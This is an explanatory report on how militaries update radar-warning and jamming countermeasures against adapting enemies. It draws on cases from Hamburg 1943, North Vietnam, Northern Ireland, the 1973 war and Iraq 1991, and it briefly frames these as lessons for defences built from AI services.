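# How armed forces update countermeasures against adapting enemies, and what the record implies for AI defences

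## What a countermeasure update is and what keeping pace means

A countermeasure is a device, setting or tactic that defeats a particular enemy weapon or sensor. Examples include a jammer that drowns out one kind of radio link and a rule that pilots stay below a certain radar's view. Most countermeasures work only against the threats their designers had in mind, so when the enemy changes its equipment or habits, people have to notice the change, work out a fix and get it to the troops. Armed forces have been doing this since the Second World War, against opponents who were watching the results.

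In early 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, American F-35 fighters flew along NATO's eastern edge and collected signals from the air defences on the other side. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, described one kind of encounter in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023). Intelligence reports placed an SA-20, a Russian surface-to-air missile system, at a particular spot, but the jet did not identify it as one. Andrle said the system might have been running in a war reserve mode, which a force keeps secret in peacetime and saves for war. The jet flagged the unknown object, airmen loaded updated data into the aircraft, and NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system. Andrle did not say how long the update took.

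People who want to build AI defences out of AI services may face the same problem. An AI service is an AI system that has a bounded task and improves through a separate development process, not by pursuing its own goals. Can the people who update such narrow defences keep up with an opponent that adapts, and what would count as keeping up?

### How a warning receiver matches a signal

The F-35 carries an elaborate version of a much older device, the radar warning receiver, which detects radar signals and shows the crew which threat is sending them. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, describes the signal's path from antenna to cockpit. Typically four small antennas, each covering a quarter of the sky around the aircraft, pick up pulses from every radar in view at once. The receiver measures each pulse's frequency, length, strength,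 direction and arrival time. A processor then groups the pulses, assuming that those with the same frequency, length and direction came from the same radar.

Within each pile, the processor subtracts each arrival time from the next to get the gap between pulses, and so the pulse rate. A gap of one millisecond means 1,000 pulses a second. USAFA ECE treats this gap as the receiver's most informative measurement, since it helps greatly to identify both the radar and what it is doing. If a 10-gigahertz radar jumps from 1,000 pulses a second to 10,000 while its direction holds steady and its signal grows stronger, it has probably stopped searching the sky and begun to track the aircraft.

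To identify the radar, the processor compares these features with a threat library, or mission data file. This is a table of known emitters (anything that sends out radio energy), which analysts build from previously recorded signals. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, call this a "memory game". Operators once looked signals up in printed tables. Computers now do the matching faster, with signals that are harder to match, but the principle is the same.

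Raytheon's *Computer Program Performance Specification* (1977), which describes software for a US Navy prototype, shows the matching most plainly. The program first listed the library entries that fitted the signal's frequency, pulse interval and pulse length. It then narrowed the list by how the radar's beam swept the sky and, if several entries remained, chose between them using weights stored in the library. Each entry also held a response code, which the program used to select up to three jamming techniques. It ranked the emitters by how dangerous they were and assigned jamming to the most dangerous first, until no jamming capacity was left.

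The library held each emitter's name and the response to it, so an emitter that matched no entry got neither. The Raytheon program classed such an emitter as "of no concern" and stopped processing it. It would have done this both to a harmless radar that nobody had listed and to a missile radar with an unfamiliar pulse rate.

Other equipment handles a failed match better. Vedula and colleagues describe recording partial and missing matches for analysts to study, and the F-35 flagged the SA-20 it could not identify. But RF Cafe's *Signal Sorting Methods and Direction Finding*, an older engineering handbook chapter, says that few warning receivers record signals for later use. That is a serious weakness in a device that depends on updates, because people have to know about a gap before they can start fixing it.

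### Five things a force can change

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual for the official American process, lists the possible responses to a changed threat: do nothing, change tactics, reprogram data or code, change existing hardware, or acquire new hardware. Reprogramming is the military term for changing the data, code or settings of equipment already in service. The manual groups data and code together, but this report separates them because changes to them differ a good deal in speed and in what they can fix. Excluding the option to do nothing, that makes five things a force can change.

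Tactics are usually the quickest to change because they need no engineering. A commander can tell crews before the next flight to stay out of a missile's range, but some missions then take longer routes or are not flown.

A data update adds or amends an entry in the threat library. Somebody has to capture the signal, analysts have to decide whether it is a real operating mode or a fault in the collecting equipment, and programmers have to write, test and distribute the entry. Changing the code takes even longer. The operational flight program, the code that reads the library and runs the equipment, handles every entry, so one mistake can disrupt recognition of threats that have not changed. Code changes therefore need extensive testing, and air forces tend to save them up for scheduled releases.

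Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do this work how long it takes. Writing a data update for a single radar could take less than a week in an emergency, but it usually took six months. New code took six months at best, a year on average for the older F-16 fighter, and three years if the F-16's software needed a new architecture. Testing took additional time.

New hardware, such as a different sensor or an extra processor, has to go through design, purchase and production, and then each aircraft has to come out of service to have it fitted.

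This order is a rule of thumb. In the worst case that RAND's interviewees described for a data update, the necessary intelligence never arrived. A force that can buy a jammer off the shelf may also get it before a large aircraft programme can rewrite its code. The gap between data and code is partly historical. When engineers first separated the two in the mid-1960s, delivering software meant burning it into memory chips. Vedula and colleagues argue that modern delivery methods have made the distinction less sharp.

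A force needs the slower options because a threat library can only express threats and responses within the range for which engineers designed it and the code that uses it. Suppose the library describes each radar by one frequency, one pulse interval and one pulse length. If a radar moves to a new fixed frequency, the force only has to enter a new number. But no single number describes a radar that jumps to a random frequency with every pulse, and the processor also can't group that radar's pulses by frequency, which is an earlier step. RF Cafe rates frequency and pulse interval as "poor or useless" for sorting such emitters. Sorting by direction still works, because a radar cannot change its bearing from one pulse to the next, but a receiver that does not already do this would need new code and possibly new antennas.

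Code, in turn, cannot classify a signal that the sensors did not detect. Some radars spread their energy so thinly that it falls below the receiver's detection threshold, and heat-seeking missiles emit no radio signal. USAFA ECE lists both as threats that a warning receiver cannot detect. Designers also cannot build a receiver that detects every signal, because making its frequency range ten times wider lets in ten times as much noise, which hides faint signals.

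Some programmers told the RAND researchers that, when short of time, they add stopgap data entries to make the system behave correctly until the proper code arrives. These entries can cause trouble later, when the new code processes data written to work around the old code.

### Four measures of pace

The obvious measure is update time, which runs from the first appearance of a new enemy method to when troops have a working counter. Update time can easily look shorter than it is, because it depends so much on when counting starts. The Department of the Air Force sets a goal of 24 hours for emergency changes, but it counts only from when someone has validated the need for a change to when the reprogramming centre releases the fix. This excludes any weeks in which the enemy used the new method and nobody noticed.

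A second measure, the share of time protected, is the fraction of days on which troops had a working counter. It is closer to what a pilot or convoy commander would want to know. It is also harder to obtain, because it requires knowing when each counter stopped working, which the enemy has good reason to hide.

The whole effort is meant to reduce harm, meaning deaths, injuries, and lost aircraft and vehicles. An earlier set of US Air Force rules, *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, described the benefit of reprogramming this way: "It reduces aircraft attrition." But harm also depends on how often the enemy attacks, how thick the armour is and where the troops go, so a fall in losses is weak evidence that the updates were the cause.

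The last measure compares what each side gives up to stay in the contest. This includes money, the time of scarce skilled engineers, and the freedom of movement a force loses when it protects itself by staying off the roads or out of the air.

These measures can give different results. While the F-35s failed to recognise the SA-20, they had a gap in their protection. A count of protected days would show that gap, but a count of losses would not, because the jets stayed on NATO's side of the border and nobody was shooting at them. Conversely, a force could have a working counter on nine days in ten and take most of its casualties on the tenth. A force could also do well on speed, protection and casualties while spending a fortune to answer changes that took the enemy an afternoon to make.

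### A simple model

The following arithmetic uses hypothetical numbers to show that update time alone does not determine protection.

Suppose that the enemy introduces a new method and the counter takes L days to arrive. Until then the force has no protection. Once the counter arrives it works perfectly, and the enemy needs R days to get round it, at which point the cycle begins again. Each cycle lasts L + R days and the force is safe for R of them, so

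share of time protected = R / (L + R).

The table gives three cases, with the number of updates that the force would have to produce in a year.

| L (days until the counter arrives) | R (days until the enemy gets round it) | Share of time protected | Unprotected days a year | Updates a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 67% | about 122 | about 4 |
| 7 | 60 | about 90% | about 38 | about 5 |
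| 7 | 7 | 50% | about 183 | about 26 |

Cutting the update time from 30 days to 7 greatly improves protection if the enemy keeps adapting at the same pace. If the enemy speeds up as well and needs only 7 days to adapt, protection falls to 50%, below the 67% the force started with, even though the force now delivers its counters more than four times as fast. It also has to produce about 26 updates a year instead of 4. Against this faster enemy, the force would need to cut its update time to three and a half days to get back to 67% protection, and to about 19 hours to reach 90%.

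The share depends only on the ratio of L to R, so whether an update time is fast or slow depends on the opponent. If a data update takes six months, the usual figure in the RAND interviews, the force's share reaches 50% only if the enemy needs at least another six months to respond. Vedula and colleagues reach a similar view by a different route. They judge that a year or more may be good enough for simple, slow-changing threats in peacetime, but that tracking the most adaptable radars in combat would take updates within minutes at most.

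The model leaves out partial protection. A counter may stop only some attacks, it reaches some units before others, and it keeps some value after the enemy adapts because enemy units don't all change their equipment at the same time. The model also treats all days as equally dangerous. An enemy with a new method will probably use it hardest while it still works, in which case the harm is concentrated in the L days and the protected share overstates how well the force is protected.

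L and R are also linked, because a rushed fix may be easier to get round. Every counter used in the field also gives the enemy something to study. A force that correctly guesses the enemy's next method can prepare its counter in advance and bring L close to zero. Likewise, an enemy that already holds several war reserve modes can make R as short as it likes until it runs out of them.

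## Countermeasures changed by hand, 1940 to 1990

Before equipment had software threat libraries, changing a countermeasure meant cutting foil to a new length, retuning a transmitter on the ground or telling crews to fly differently. For some of these changes, historians know both when the enemy adapted and when the countermeasure changed in response, so they can work out how long the update took.

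### Foil against German night fighters

By 1942 Germany had divided the night sky along the bombers' routes into boxes. In each box a controller on the ground followed a bomber by radar and steered a fighter towards it by radio, until the fighter's crew could find it with their own short-range radar. British scientists could disrupt both radars cheaply with strips of foil, which reflect radar best when they are about half as long as its wavelength. Both radars worked at wavelengths of roughly 50 to 60 centimetres, so strips a little under 30 centimetres long filled their screens with false echoes.

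The RAF held this foil, code-named Window, in reserve for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* explains that the government feared Germany would copy it and blind Britain's own radar. General Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, thought the delay had helped Britain. After the war he said that German industry could probably have built large numbers of resistant radars if the foil had come earlier. By July 1943, according to his account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the V-2 rocket and other work had taken up almost all the spare capacity. Kammhuber had an obvious interest in blaming industry. If he was right, the delay lengthened the time Germany needed to respond, but using the foil sooner might have reduced a year of bomber losses.

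Crews first dropped the foil over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. By the count on Weapons and Warfare, 746 aircraft bombed the city. A few dozen others had also set out, and 12 of the whole force failed to return. A newspaper report reprinted in *Heinl radio business letter (July-Dec 1945)* described the losses as the lowest for any heavy attack on Germany.

Germany first responded by changing tactics. Earlier that month Major Hajo Herrmann had tried sending fighters over the target city to find bombers by eye, while German guns were still firing into the same sky. This was dangerous but needed no radar, and Weapons and Warfare rates it a very successful last resort once the foil had blinded the controllers. The controllers also stopped steering fighters one at a time. In a passage quoted by Spartacus Educational, Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's bombers, said they instead broadcast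 a running commentary on the bombers' height, direction and position to large numbers of fighters at once. The British then jammed the broadcasts with an airborne transmitter called Cigar.

The technical reply took longer. In the autumn of 1943 German squadrons began to receive SN-2, a fighter radar with a wavelength of more than three metres. Foil cut for the old radars hardly affected it. SN-2 was in wide use by early 1944, and on the night of 30 March the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg. The radar was only partly responsible, since the moon was bright and the bombers flew a long straight route.

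The British did not have an SN-2 radar to examine until 13 July 1944, when a lost German crew landed their Junkers 88 at Woodbridge in Suffolk. Within about two weeks, RAF crews were dropping longer foil that worked against it. The Junkers also carried a receiver that homed on the tail-warning radar in British bombers. That radar was meant to protect the bombers but had been leading fighters to them, so the RAF removed it.

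The British update took about nine months from the arrival of SN-2 in German squadrons, but only two weeks from the landing at Woodbridge. Longer foil is easy to design and make, so nearly all the delay came from not having the enemy's equipment. The Germans knew at once what had gone wrong over Hamburg but had to wait for production, and they relied on new tactics in the meantime.

Britain made most of the later moves. Nalty's *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, a US Air Force official history, describes how ground stations in Britain jammed the German early-warning radars in the war's final year to create an electronic screen. A few decoy bombers emerged from it, dropping foil to imitate a large raid, while the real force approached elsewhere behind its own jamming and foil. German engineers moved later SN-2 sets to other frequencies, but by then Allied armies had overrun the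 radar stations in France and Germany was short of fuel.

### Guided missiles over North Vietnam

American bombers used similar equipment over Korea, and it worked well enough. By the mid-1950s, however, radar operators could change frequency, which exposed a trade-off that recurs in the later contests. A jammer that puts all its power into a narrow band drowns out a radar there but misses one that changes frequency, while spreading the power over a wide band may leave it too weak at each frequency.

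On 24 July 1965, a Soviet-designed SA-2 missile shot down an American F-4C west of Hanoi and damaged the other three aircraft in its flight. The battery's radar, which NATO called Fan Song, tracked both the target and the missile while a computer sent the missile steering commands by radio. This gave a pilot two possible warnings. Operators doubled the radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch to sharpen the picture, and the steering signal began within four seconds after launch. A pilot who knew a missile was coming could make a diving turn that the missile could not follow.

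The Air Force immediately responded by flying low, because Fan Song could not track fast aircraft below about 3,000 feet. On 27 July, 46 F-105s attacked two missile sites at 50 to 100 feet. Guns shot down four, and a fifth, damaged by gunfire, collided with its escort on the way home. One of the sites may have been a decoy. By the end of the year, light and medium guns accounted for 90 percent of American losses over the North, by Nalty's figures. The missiles did much of their damage indirectly, by driving aircraft down into the gunfire, so a count of aircraft hit by missiles understates their effect. Werrell makes the same point about the whole war in *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence.

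Finding the batteries was hard too. At first it took six to eight hours to photograph a site, read the film and send bombers. Drones that induced radar crews to transmit cut this to three hours, which was still long enough for a missile battalion to pack up and leave.

In August 1965 the Air Force's chief of staff ordered a search for countermeasures. Engineers fitted four two-seat F-100Fs with receivers that could detect Fan Song radars and show their direction, and crews tested them in Florida from 11 October to 18 November. The aircraft, called Wild Weasels, went to Thailand later that month. Guns shot down one of the four on 20 December. Two days later, Wild Weasels led bombers to their first successful attack on a missile site, five months after the first loss to a missile.

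The jamming pod, a noise transmitter hung under the wing, took much longer, even though the Air Force had been working on it since 1959. The version it sent to Southeast Asia in the spring of 1965 broke up internally at high speed, and its shape twisted the aircraft's wing tips. Engineers strengthened it without radically changing the design. Testing resumed in January 1966, and 25 pods went to Thailand for a combat trial that began on 26 September, fourteen months after the first loss. The pods became standard equipment early in 1967. American engineers already knew how to jam the radar, but it took time to make a pod that would survive on a fighter and then to build enough of them.

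The pods also allowed pilots to change tactics. Four aircraft flying a set distance apart produced overlapping noise that hid their range and direction from Fan Song. They could then attack from 12,000 to 15,000 feet, above the worst of the light guns. It is difficult to divide the credit between the pod and the altitude, because each depended on the other. Nalty gives the number of missiles that the defenders fired for each aircraft they shot down:

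| Period | Aircraft shot down | Missiles fired per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 1966 | without pods | 37 |
| April to October 1967 | with pods | about 83 |
| April to October 1972 | with pods | 65 |

A separate comparison of Air Force losses in the same region showed a loss rate four times as high without pods as with them. Nalty considered neither set of figures conclusive, because the weather, the targets and both sides' skill also changed. When the Pentagon asked in 1966 how well the countermeasures worked, Air Force headquarters had trouble finding reliable data. Systematic reporting began only in March 1967 and relied on the National Security Agency's intercepts of North Vietnamese radar and communications.

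#### How the defenders replied

The North Vietnamese answered most of these moves by operating their existing equipment differently. Against the warning receivers, they tracked approaching aircraft with other radars and kept Fan Song on standby. When the aircraft came within range, operators switched Fan Song on directly at the higher pulse rate, so the receivers never picked up the doubling in pulse rate that was supposed to warn the pilot.

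The Wild Weasels began firing Shrike, a missile that homes on radar transmissions, in April 1966. Fan Song crews learned to recognise the launch and switch off their radars. They also cut their transmissions from 10 or 12 minutes to three or less. Of the first 107 Shrikes, intelligence analysts confirmed one hit and counted another 38 as probable. Yet a radar that is switched off cannot guide missiles, so Shrike protected aircraft even when it hit nothing. Between April and September 1972, Air Force crews fired 908 radar-homing missiles of two kinds. They scored only three confirmed hits but forced 185 active radars to shut down.

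Operators also learned to aim at the source of the jamming, which they could follow across their screens and locate by comparing bearings from two radars. In November 1967 missiles shot down eight aircraft within four days despite the pods. Investigators found that some Fan Songs had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band the pods covered, and that pilots had been flying closer together to bomb more accurately. Headquarters immediately ordered wider formations and different pod settings. Ground crews could change the settings before take-off using controls on the outside of the pod, so diagnosing the problem took longer than fixing it.

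The next month American pods began jamming the beacon in the missile's tail, which the battery needed to steer it. From then until 1 April 1968 the defenders fired about 495 missiles at the F-105s that hunted radars, and shot down three of the aircraft. Two had been jamming the tracking radar instead of the beacon. In 1968 the North Vietnamese introduced an optical sight that could follow the target and that no jammer could affect, but they still needed the beacon to follow their own missile. In 1972 fighter-bomber crews still rated beacon jamming as their best electronic protection.

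During the long pause in bombing North Vietnam's heartland, the Americans forgot some of what they had learned. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Belli was flying a Wild Weasel without its jammer when a missile shot him down in December 1971. He blamed high staff turnover and a light threat, and called it a case of "lessons learned and forgotten".

#### December 1972

The US Air Force sent B-52s against Hanoi on 18 December 1972. Three waves approached on the same heading and made the same sharp turn west after bombing. The jammers protected a B-52 poorly in that turn because banking pointed their strongest signal away from the missile site. North Vietnamese missile crews tracked the bombers by their jamming noise, estimated their distance from their usual altitude of about 35,000 feet, and switched on their Fan Song radars for only a few seconds. The Air Force lost three bombers that night, none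 the next night and six on the third.

The planners had already had a warning on 22 November, when a missile crew used the same method to shoot down a B-52 as it turned away from a target near Vinh. It was the first B-52 that missile crews had destroyed in the war. Officers knew that the steep turn weakened the jamming, but kept it because it got the bombers out of range sooner. Most of the force stopped making the turn on 21 December. The update took three days from the first losses over Hanoi, or 29 days from the loss near Vinh.

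Some of the hurried fixes went wrong. On 21 December electronic warfare officers switched one more jammer on each bomber from jamming the tracking radar to jamming the missile beacon. A formal analysis of the first night arrived on the 23rd and seemed to support the change, because all three lost bombers had belonged to groups that did not jam the beacon. Tests in Florida then indicated that the B-52's antennas were poorly suited to beacon jamming, and the missiles seemed to have a stronger beacon than before. By 26 December most of the jammers were jamming the tracking radar again.

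Hardware lagged behind. The defenders had begun guiding missiles with a gun-control radar in a different frequency band, and Werrell notes that the Americans had no equipment to warn of it or jam it. They quickly installed jammers, but the version of the Shrike missile that could home on that radar did not arrive until 27 December. The problem with foil was simpler. Winds had scattered the narrow corridors of foil, so about 15 percent of bombers were covered when they released their bombs. Crews switched to spreading it in wide blankets, and coverage rose to 85 percent.

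Missiles destroyed 15 B-52s in eleven nights of bombing, nine of them in the first three. Werrell's figures put the loss rate at about 3 percent of sorties on those three nights and imply about 1.4 percent afterwards. The new tactics do not explain all of the improvement, because the defenders fired fewer missiles. On 18 December they fired 164 at a force of 121 bombers, and on the 26th they fired 68 at a force of 120. Nalty's nightly counts show 63 missiles fired for each bomber lost in the first three nights and about 53 in the rest, so the average missile was no less dangerous after the tactics changed.

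Part of that drop probably came from better tactics, since all the bombers attacked within 15 minutes on the 26th and gave the missile crews little time to shoot. Missile shortages also contributed, because mines and bombing had cut off fresh supplies by the time the Americans made the last move of the campaign. The ratios are rough because the sources disagree on the total number of missiles, with 882 in Nalty and 1,285 in Werrell.

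The protection required many other aircraft, with 99 supporting the 120 bombers on 26 December. Nobody established how many losses electronic countermeasures prevented over the whole war. Werrell cites an Air Force officer who estimated that they cut losses by 25 percent and a Navy officer who estimated 80 percent.

### Radio-controlled bombs in Northern Ireland

The British army's contest with the Provisional IRA lasted far longer, and much of its technical history remains secret. The IRA used bombs from 1968 to 2005, most heavily between 1972 and 1976, according to a speaker at a National Academies workshop. It began with crude devices made from common materials and became steadily more skilled. Withington (2024) writes in *Counter-IED Equipment* that groups in Northern Ireland pioneered radio-controlled bombs from the 1970s. A radio trigger let the bomber wait at a distance and choose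 when to set off the bomb.

The army protected its bases with fixed jammers and its foot patrols with backpack jammers. According to Covert History (2025), a blog on the intelligence side of the conflict, the main weakness was that blocking a radio channel worked only when the army knew the codes in use. A soldier's battery could not jam every channel, and trying to do so would have jammed the patrol's own radios. American jammers had faced a milder form of this trade-off in the 1950s. These limits let the IRA get round a jammer by changing the kind of signal it used or going back to triggers that used no radio, and the army then had to work out what had changed.

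The army had a better source of evidence than the RAF had in 1944, because an unexploded device can show how its trigger worked. Bomb disposal teams had made more than 6,300 devices safe by 2007. Twenty team members died, most in the early 1970s, before the army rethought its procedures in response.

Without dates for individual jammers and triggers, nobody outside the army can calculate update times for this contest. It was probably hard for the army to win because a few expert bomb makers could change a design without re-equipping or retraining thousands of people, and because one device that got past the jammers could do great harm. On 27 August 1979, years after the army began jamming, two radio-controlled bombs at Warrenpoint killed 18 soldiers, the army's worst loss of the conflict. The jammers also stopped attacks, but these left little public trace.

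Covert History argues that without this technical contest the whole of Northern Ireland could have become a no-go area for British troops. That may be true of Belfast and of foot patrols. In south Armagh, near the Irish border, bombs had made the roads so dangerous by the mid-1970s that the army moved most troops and supplies by helicopter. Avoiding the roads probably saved more lives there than any jammer, but it left the IRA with considerable control over how the army could move. Neither side found a final technical answer, and both were still adapting when ceasefires and a political settlement ended the campaign in the 1990s.

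## Threat libraries and the formal reprogramming process

When some Fan Song radars changed frequency in November 1967, American ground crews could respond by adjusting controls on the outside of a jamming pod. A receiver that automatically identifies many kinds of radar depends instead on its threat library, and the US Air Force has a standing organisation to update these libraries.

### Why the threat data is separate

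Engineers began separating threat data from code in the mid-1960s, when they still burned software into memory chips. With a separate data file, they did not have to replace the whole program whenever a new radar appeared.

A list of known radars was useful because radars changed slowly. Britain's first operational radar, Chain Home, sent 25 pulses a second because its builders had wired it that way. Later radars could switch between signals, at first only when someone swapped a circuit board. But Vedula and colleagues explain that each signal still carried clear traces of the hardware that produced it. Analysts who had recorded a radar once could expect to recognise it years later, which is why the RAND researchers used the term "memory game". From the 1970s, digital encoding made recognition harder, because describing some radars took dozens more measurements than the handful early receivers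 had used.

The Department of the Air Force's 2021 manual also divides authority along this split, letting the commands that fly the aircraft change the threat data but not the operational flight program. The 53rd Electronic Warfare Group in Florida writes the threat libraries for most combat aircraft, and an office in Georgia maintains the code for most of the fleet. The manual calls both kinds of organisation reprogramming centres.

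### The four steps

The manual divides the work into detecting a change, determining its impact, reprogramming the equipment and delivering the result. To detect changes, intelligence agencies record foreign signals, and a squadron in Texas runs software that flags any recording whose measurements differ from the known values. Aircrews can also reveal a change by reporting equipment that failed to warn them or gave a wrong warning.

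The table lists the main messages. A major command is one of the Air Force's largest divisions, such as Air Combat Command, which is responsible for most combat aircraft.

| Step | Message | From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Threat change validation request | Reprogramming centre | Intelligence centre responsible for the emitter, and the National Security Agency | Asks whether the signal is a real mode of the enemy system |
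| Detect | Threat change validation message | Those analysts | Reprogramming centre | Gives their answer |
| Detect | Operational change request | Usually a flying unit's electronic warfare officer | Major command, with a copy to the centre | Reports a fault and asks for a fix |
| Detect | Software change message | Centre that handles data | Centre that handles code | Reports that the fix involves code or hardware |
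| Determine impact | System impact message | Reprogramming centre | Flying units and commands | Explains what the equipment will get wrong and what crews should do meanwhile |
| Reprogram | Reprogramming impact message and maintenance instructions | Reprogramming centre | Flying units and commands | Explain what the fix changes and how to load it |
| Deliver | Implementation message | Major command | Flying units, with a copy to the centre | Authorises units to load the fix |
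| Deliver | Unit loading message | Flying unit | Major command and centre | Reports that the unit has loaded the fix, and any problems |

In wartime, a headquarters cell that coordinates electronic warfare can replace the major command in several of these exchanges. The implementation message gives permission but is not an order, and the local commander ultimately decides which software to load.

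Each request has one of three priorities: emergency, urgent or routine. For an emergency change, normally during combat, the centre drops all other work and operates round the clock, aiming to release the fix within 24 hours of validation. Urgent changes are typical of a crisis. Staff work on them in normal hours, ahead of everything except emergencies, and the fix should reach flying units within 72 hours of validation. The command and the centre can agree on a longer period if the change is complex. Routine changes wait for the next scheduled block of updates.

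Centres can start work on a strange signal before they hear from the intelligence analysts. The early start may save an aircraft if the signal is real, and it wastes a day or two of some engineers' time if the signal turns out to be a recording fault.

The fastest emergency updates may be a poor guide to how quickly a centre could deal with an entirely new signal. Vedula and colleagues found that emergency fixes are quick partly because many need little new intelligence. Somebody may already have recorded the threat in another region, or the fault may lie in an existing entry.

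### An invented example

The manual is the source of the steps in this example, but the radar, the times and the numbers are invented.

At 6 a.m. on a Monday during a war, an enemy raises the pulse rate of Radar K, a missile radar, from 2,000 to 3,100 pulses a second. Nobody on the other side notices. At 6 a.m. on Wednesday, a fighter pilot lands and reports that the receiver gave no warning of a missile. By 8 a.m. the wing's electronic warfare officer has sent an emergency operational change request to Air Combat Command and copied the centre in Florida.

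Meanwhile, the squadron in Texas has flagged a signal recorded in the same area. It has Radar K's frequency and pulse length but the wrong pulse rate. The Florida centre asks the intelligence analysts whether this is a real mode and, without waiting for an answer, plays the signal into a copy of the fighter's receiver in a laboratory. The receiver does not identify it, because the library entry for Radar K accepts only 1,900 to 2,100 pulses a second. In a system impact message to the wing, the centre describes the gap and advises crews to stay 40 kilometres away from known Radar K sites. At noon Air Combat Command validates the request.

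The programmers write a second entry for Radar K, covering 3,050 to 3,150 pulses a second. They had first considered widening the existing entry to cover 1,900 to 3,200, but merchant ships in the area use a navigation radar on a similar frequency at 2,500, so the wider entry would have caused a false missile warning whenever a ship sailed past. That evening the analysts confirm that the mode is real.

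The new library passes its laboratory tests, and the centre releases it at 8 a.m. on Thursday. The centre posts the file on a classified network and phones the wing, because units have to fetch it themselves. Air Combat Command authorises loading, the wing commander agrees, and ground crews finish loading the last aircraft at 6 a.m. on Friday. The wing then reports back.

The centre took 20 hours from validation to release, within the 24-hour goal. The update time was 96 hours, and half of that had passed before the pilot reported.

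### What testing protects against

A library entry covers a range of values for each measurement. If two entries overlap, a signal in the overlap could belong to either emitter, so each new entry can make it harder to recognise an emitter that has not changed.

Libraries therefore need data on harmless emitters as well. The Air Force sorts emitter data by colour: red for hostile systems, blue for American military ones, grey for non-hostile systems of other militaries, and white for civilian ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ALR-56C receiver in the F-15 fighter labels a signal as a particular friend or threat and also manages the aircraft's other countermeasures systems. A wrong label could lead the aircraft to jam a friendly radar, or leave the crew with no warning of a missile radar mistaken for a civilian one.

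These mistakes are getting harder to avoid. Commercial communications increasingly share frequencies with radars, and Vedula and colleagues note that some modern radars use signals that closely resemble commercial ones.

New data can also cause false fault reports in the equipment that ground crews use to load and check it. Centres test for this before they release routine and urgent data. They release emergency data first and run these tests afterwards, but they always test new code against the support equipment.

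In the laboratory, engineers can test a new library only against signals that somebody has recorded or predicted, so a library can pass every test and still miss a mode that the enemy has kept secret.

### Israel's warning equipment in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, protected by dense Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles and guns. Both armies had the SA-6, a mobile missile system that had never been used in combat. *Archie, Flak, AAA, SAM*, an earlier version of Werrell's history, notes that North Vietnam had not used it, so the American campaign there had produced no wartime recordings of its radar.

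During the fighting along the Suez Canal before the 1970 ceasefire, Time magazine reported that SA-2 missiles had shot down three Israeli Phantom jets in three weeks. Israeli technicians blamed missiles tuned to new frequencies, which the aircraft's countermeasures equipment could not detect. The pilots trusted the equipment to divert the missiles and did not take evasive action in time. A new library entry would not have helped, because the equipment could not pick up the signals in the first place.

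In 1973 Israel had effective countermeasures against the older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles. It had none against the SA-6, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), although Egypt and Syria had acquired 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973. Egyptian and Syrian air defences also used so many frequency bands that no fighter could have carried enough jammers to cover them all.

It is less clear how much warning of the SA-6 Israeli pilots had. According to SimHQ, a website for flight-simulation hobbyists, Israeli warning receivers were hurriedly modified in the field with American help, and by the third day of the war they could reliably sound a tone in the pilot's earphones when an SA-6 launched in his direction. If that is right, the original receivers did not reliably warn of a launch, and the fix required changing the equipment, not just its data. The fix would also have been very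 fast, which is a reason for caution because the site is a weak source.

The CIA study offers some support. It reports that pilots above 10,000 feet had enough warning of an SA-6 launch to take evasive action, but does not say that the warning came from a receiver. Some warnings came from people. Army Aviation's *Arab Ace in the Recent 20 Day War* describes Israeli helicopter crews who watched for launches and alerted the attacking aircraft.

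Israel lost 109 aircraft, 81 of them to missiles and guns on the ground. The CIA attributed 40 losses to the SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 combined and 31 to guns, so its figures do not show how many aircraft the SA-6 alone destroyed. Israel's loss rate was lower than in 1967, so the figures also do not show that the missing countermeasure made the war unusually deadly for Israeli pilots. On the Egyptian front, the rate fell from 1.69 aircraft per 100 sorties in the first four days to 0.29 afterwards, mainly because the Israeli air force stopped attacking the heavily defended canal bridges.

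The greater harm was to the aircraft's ability to attack ground targets. Flying above 10,000 feet and dodging missiles made bombing much less accurate, and pilots almost entirely gave up strafing and napalm attacks, which needed a long, low approach. Conditions over part of the Egyptian front improved late in the war, after Israeli ground troops crossed the canal and overran missile sites. The CIA concluded that electronic warfare made no major difference to the outcome.

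Ignorance of the missiles explains only part of this. *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* (Bolia, 2004) argues that the Israeli air force knew about the missile screen and had worked out ways to destroy the batteries. Military intelligence had promised at least 48 hours' notice of an attack, so the air force's plans assumed that Israel would strike first, but that notice never came.

Israel's navy did much better in the 1973 war. In 1967 Egyptian boats had sunk an Israeli destroyer with Styx missiles, hitting it with three of the four they fired. The navy spent the next six years preparing for that weapon. It fitted small, fast boats with receivers that detected the Styx search radar and with rockets that scattered radar-reflecting chaff in the missile's path. In 1973 Arab crews fired about 50 Styx missiles and hit nothing, partly because they fired from maximum range and left their radars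 on. But unlike the air force facing the SA-6, the navy had also already seen its enemy's missile in action and had years to prepare.

### Western equipment in Iraqi hands

Iraq's air defences in 1991 raised a different problem for threat libraries, because Iraq and its opponents used some of the same equipment. Air Power Australia describes a national network built on Soviet lines, with large Soviet search radars at important sites. Western air forces had been studying such equipment for decades. But Iraq also had French-built Mirage F1 fighters, Franco-German Roland missiles, and American-made Hawk missiles captured in Kuwait. France, which fought against Iraq, also flew Mirage F1s.

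A receiver might identify a Mirage's radar correctly and still leave the crew unsure whether the aircraft was friendly, because the radar's pulse rate does not show who is operating it. Small differences between export versions may help, if somebody has measured them. Otherwise crews need other evidence, such as location, flight plans or the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft send.

The 2021 manual notes that an American system sold to a friendly country can become hostile if that country's politics change. Friendly and hostile forces would then have the same type of radar. Programme offices therefore have to supply signal data on an exported system before it leaves American control. This is far easier than recording the signals later from a hostile country, though the buyer may modify the equipment after delivery.

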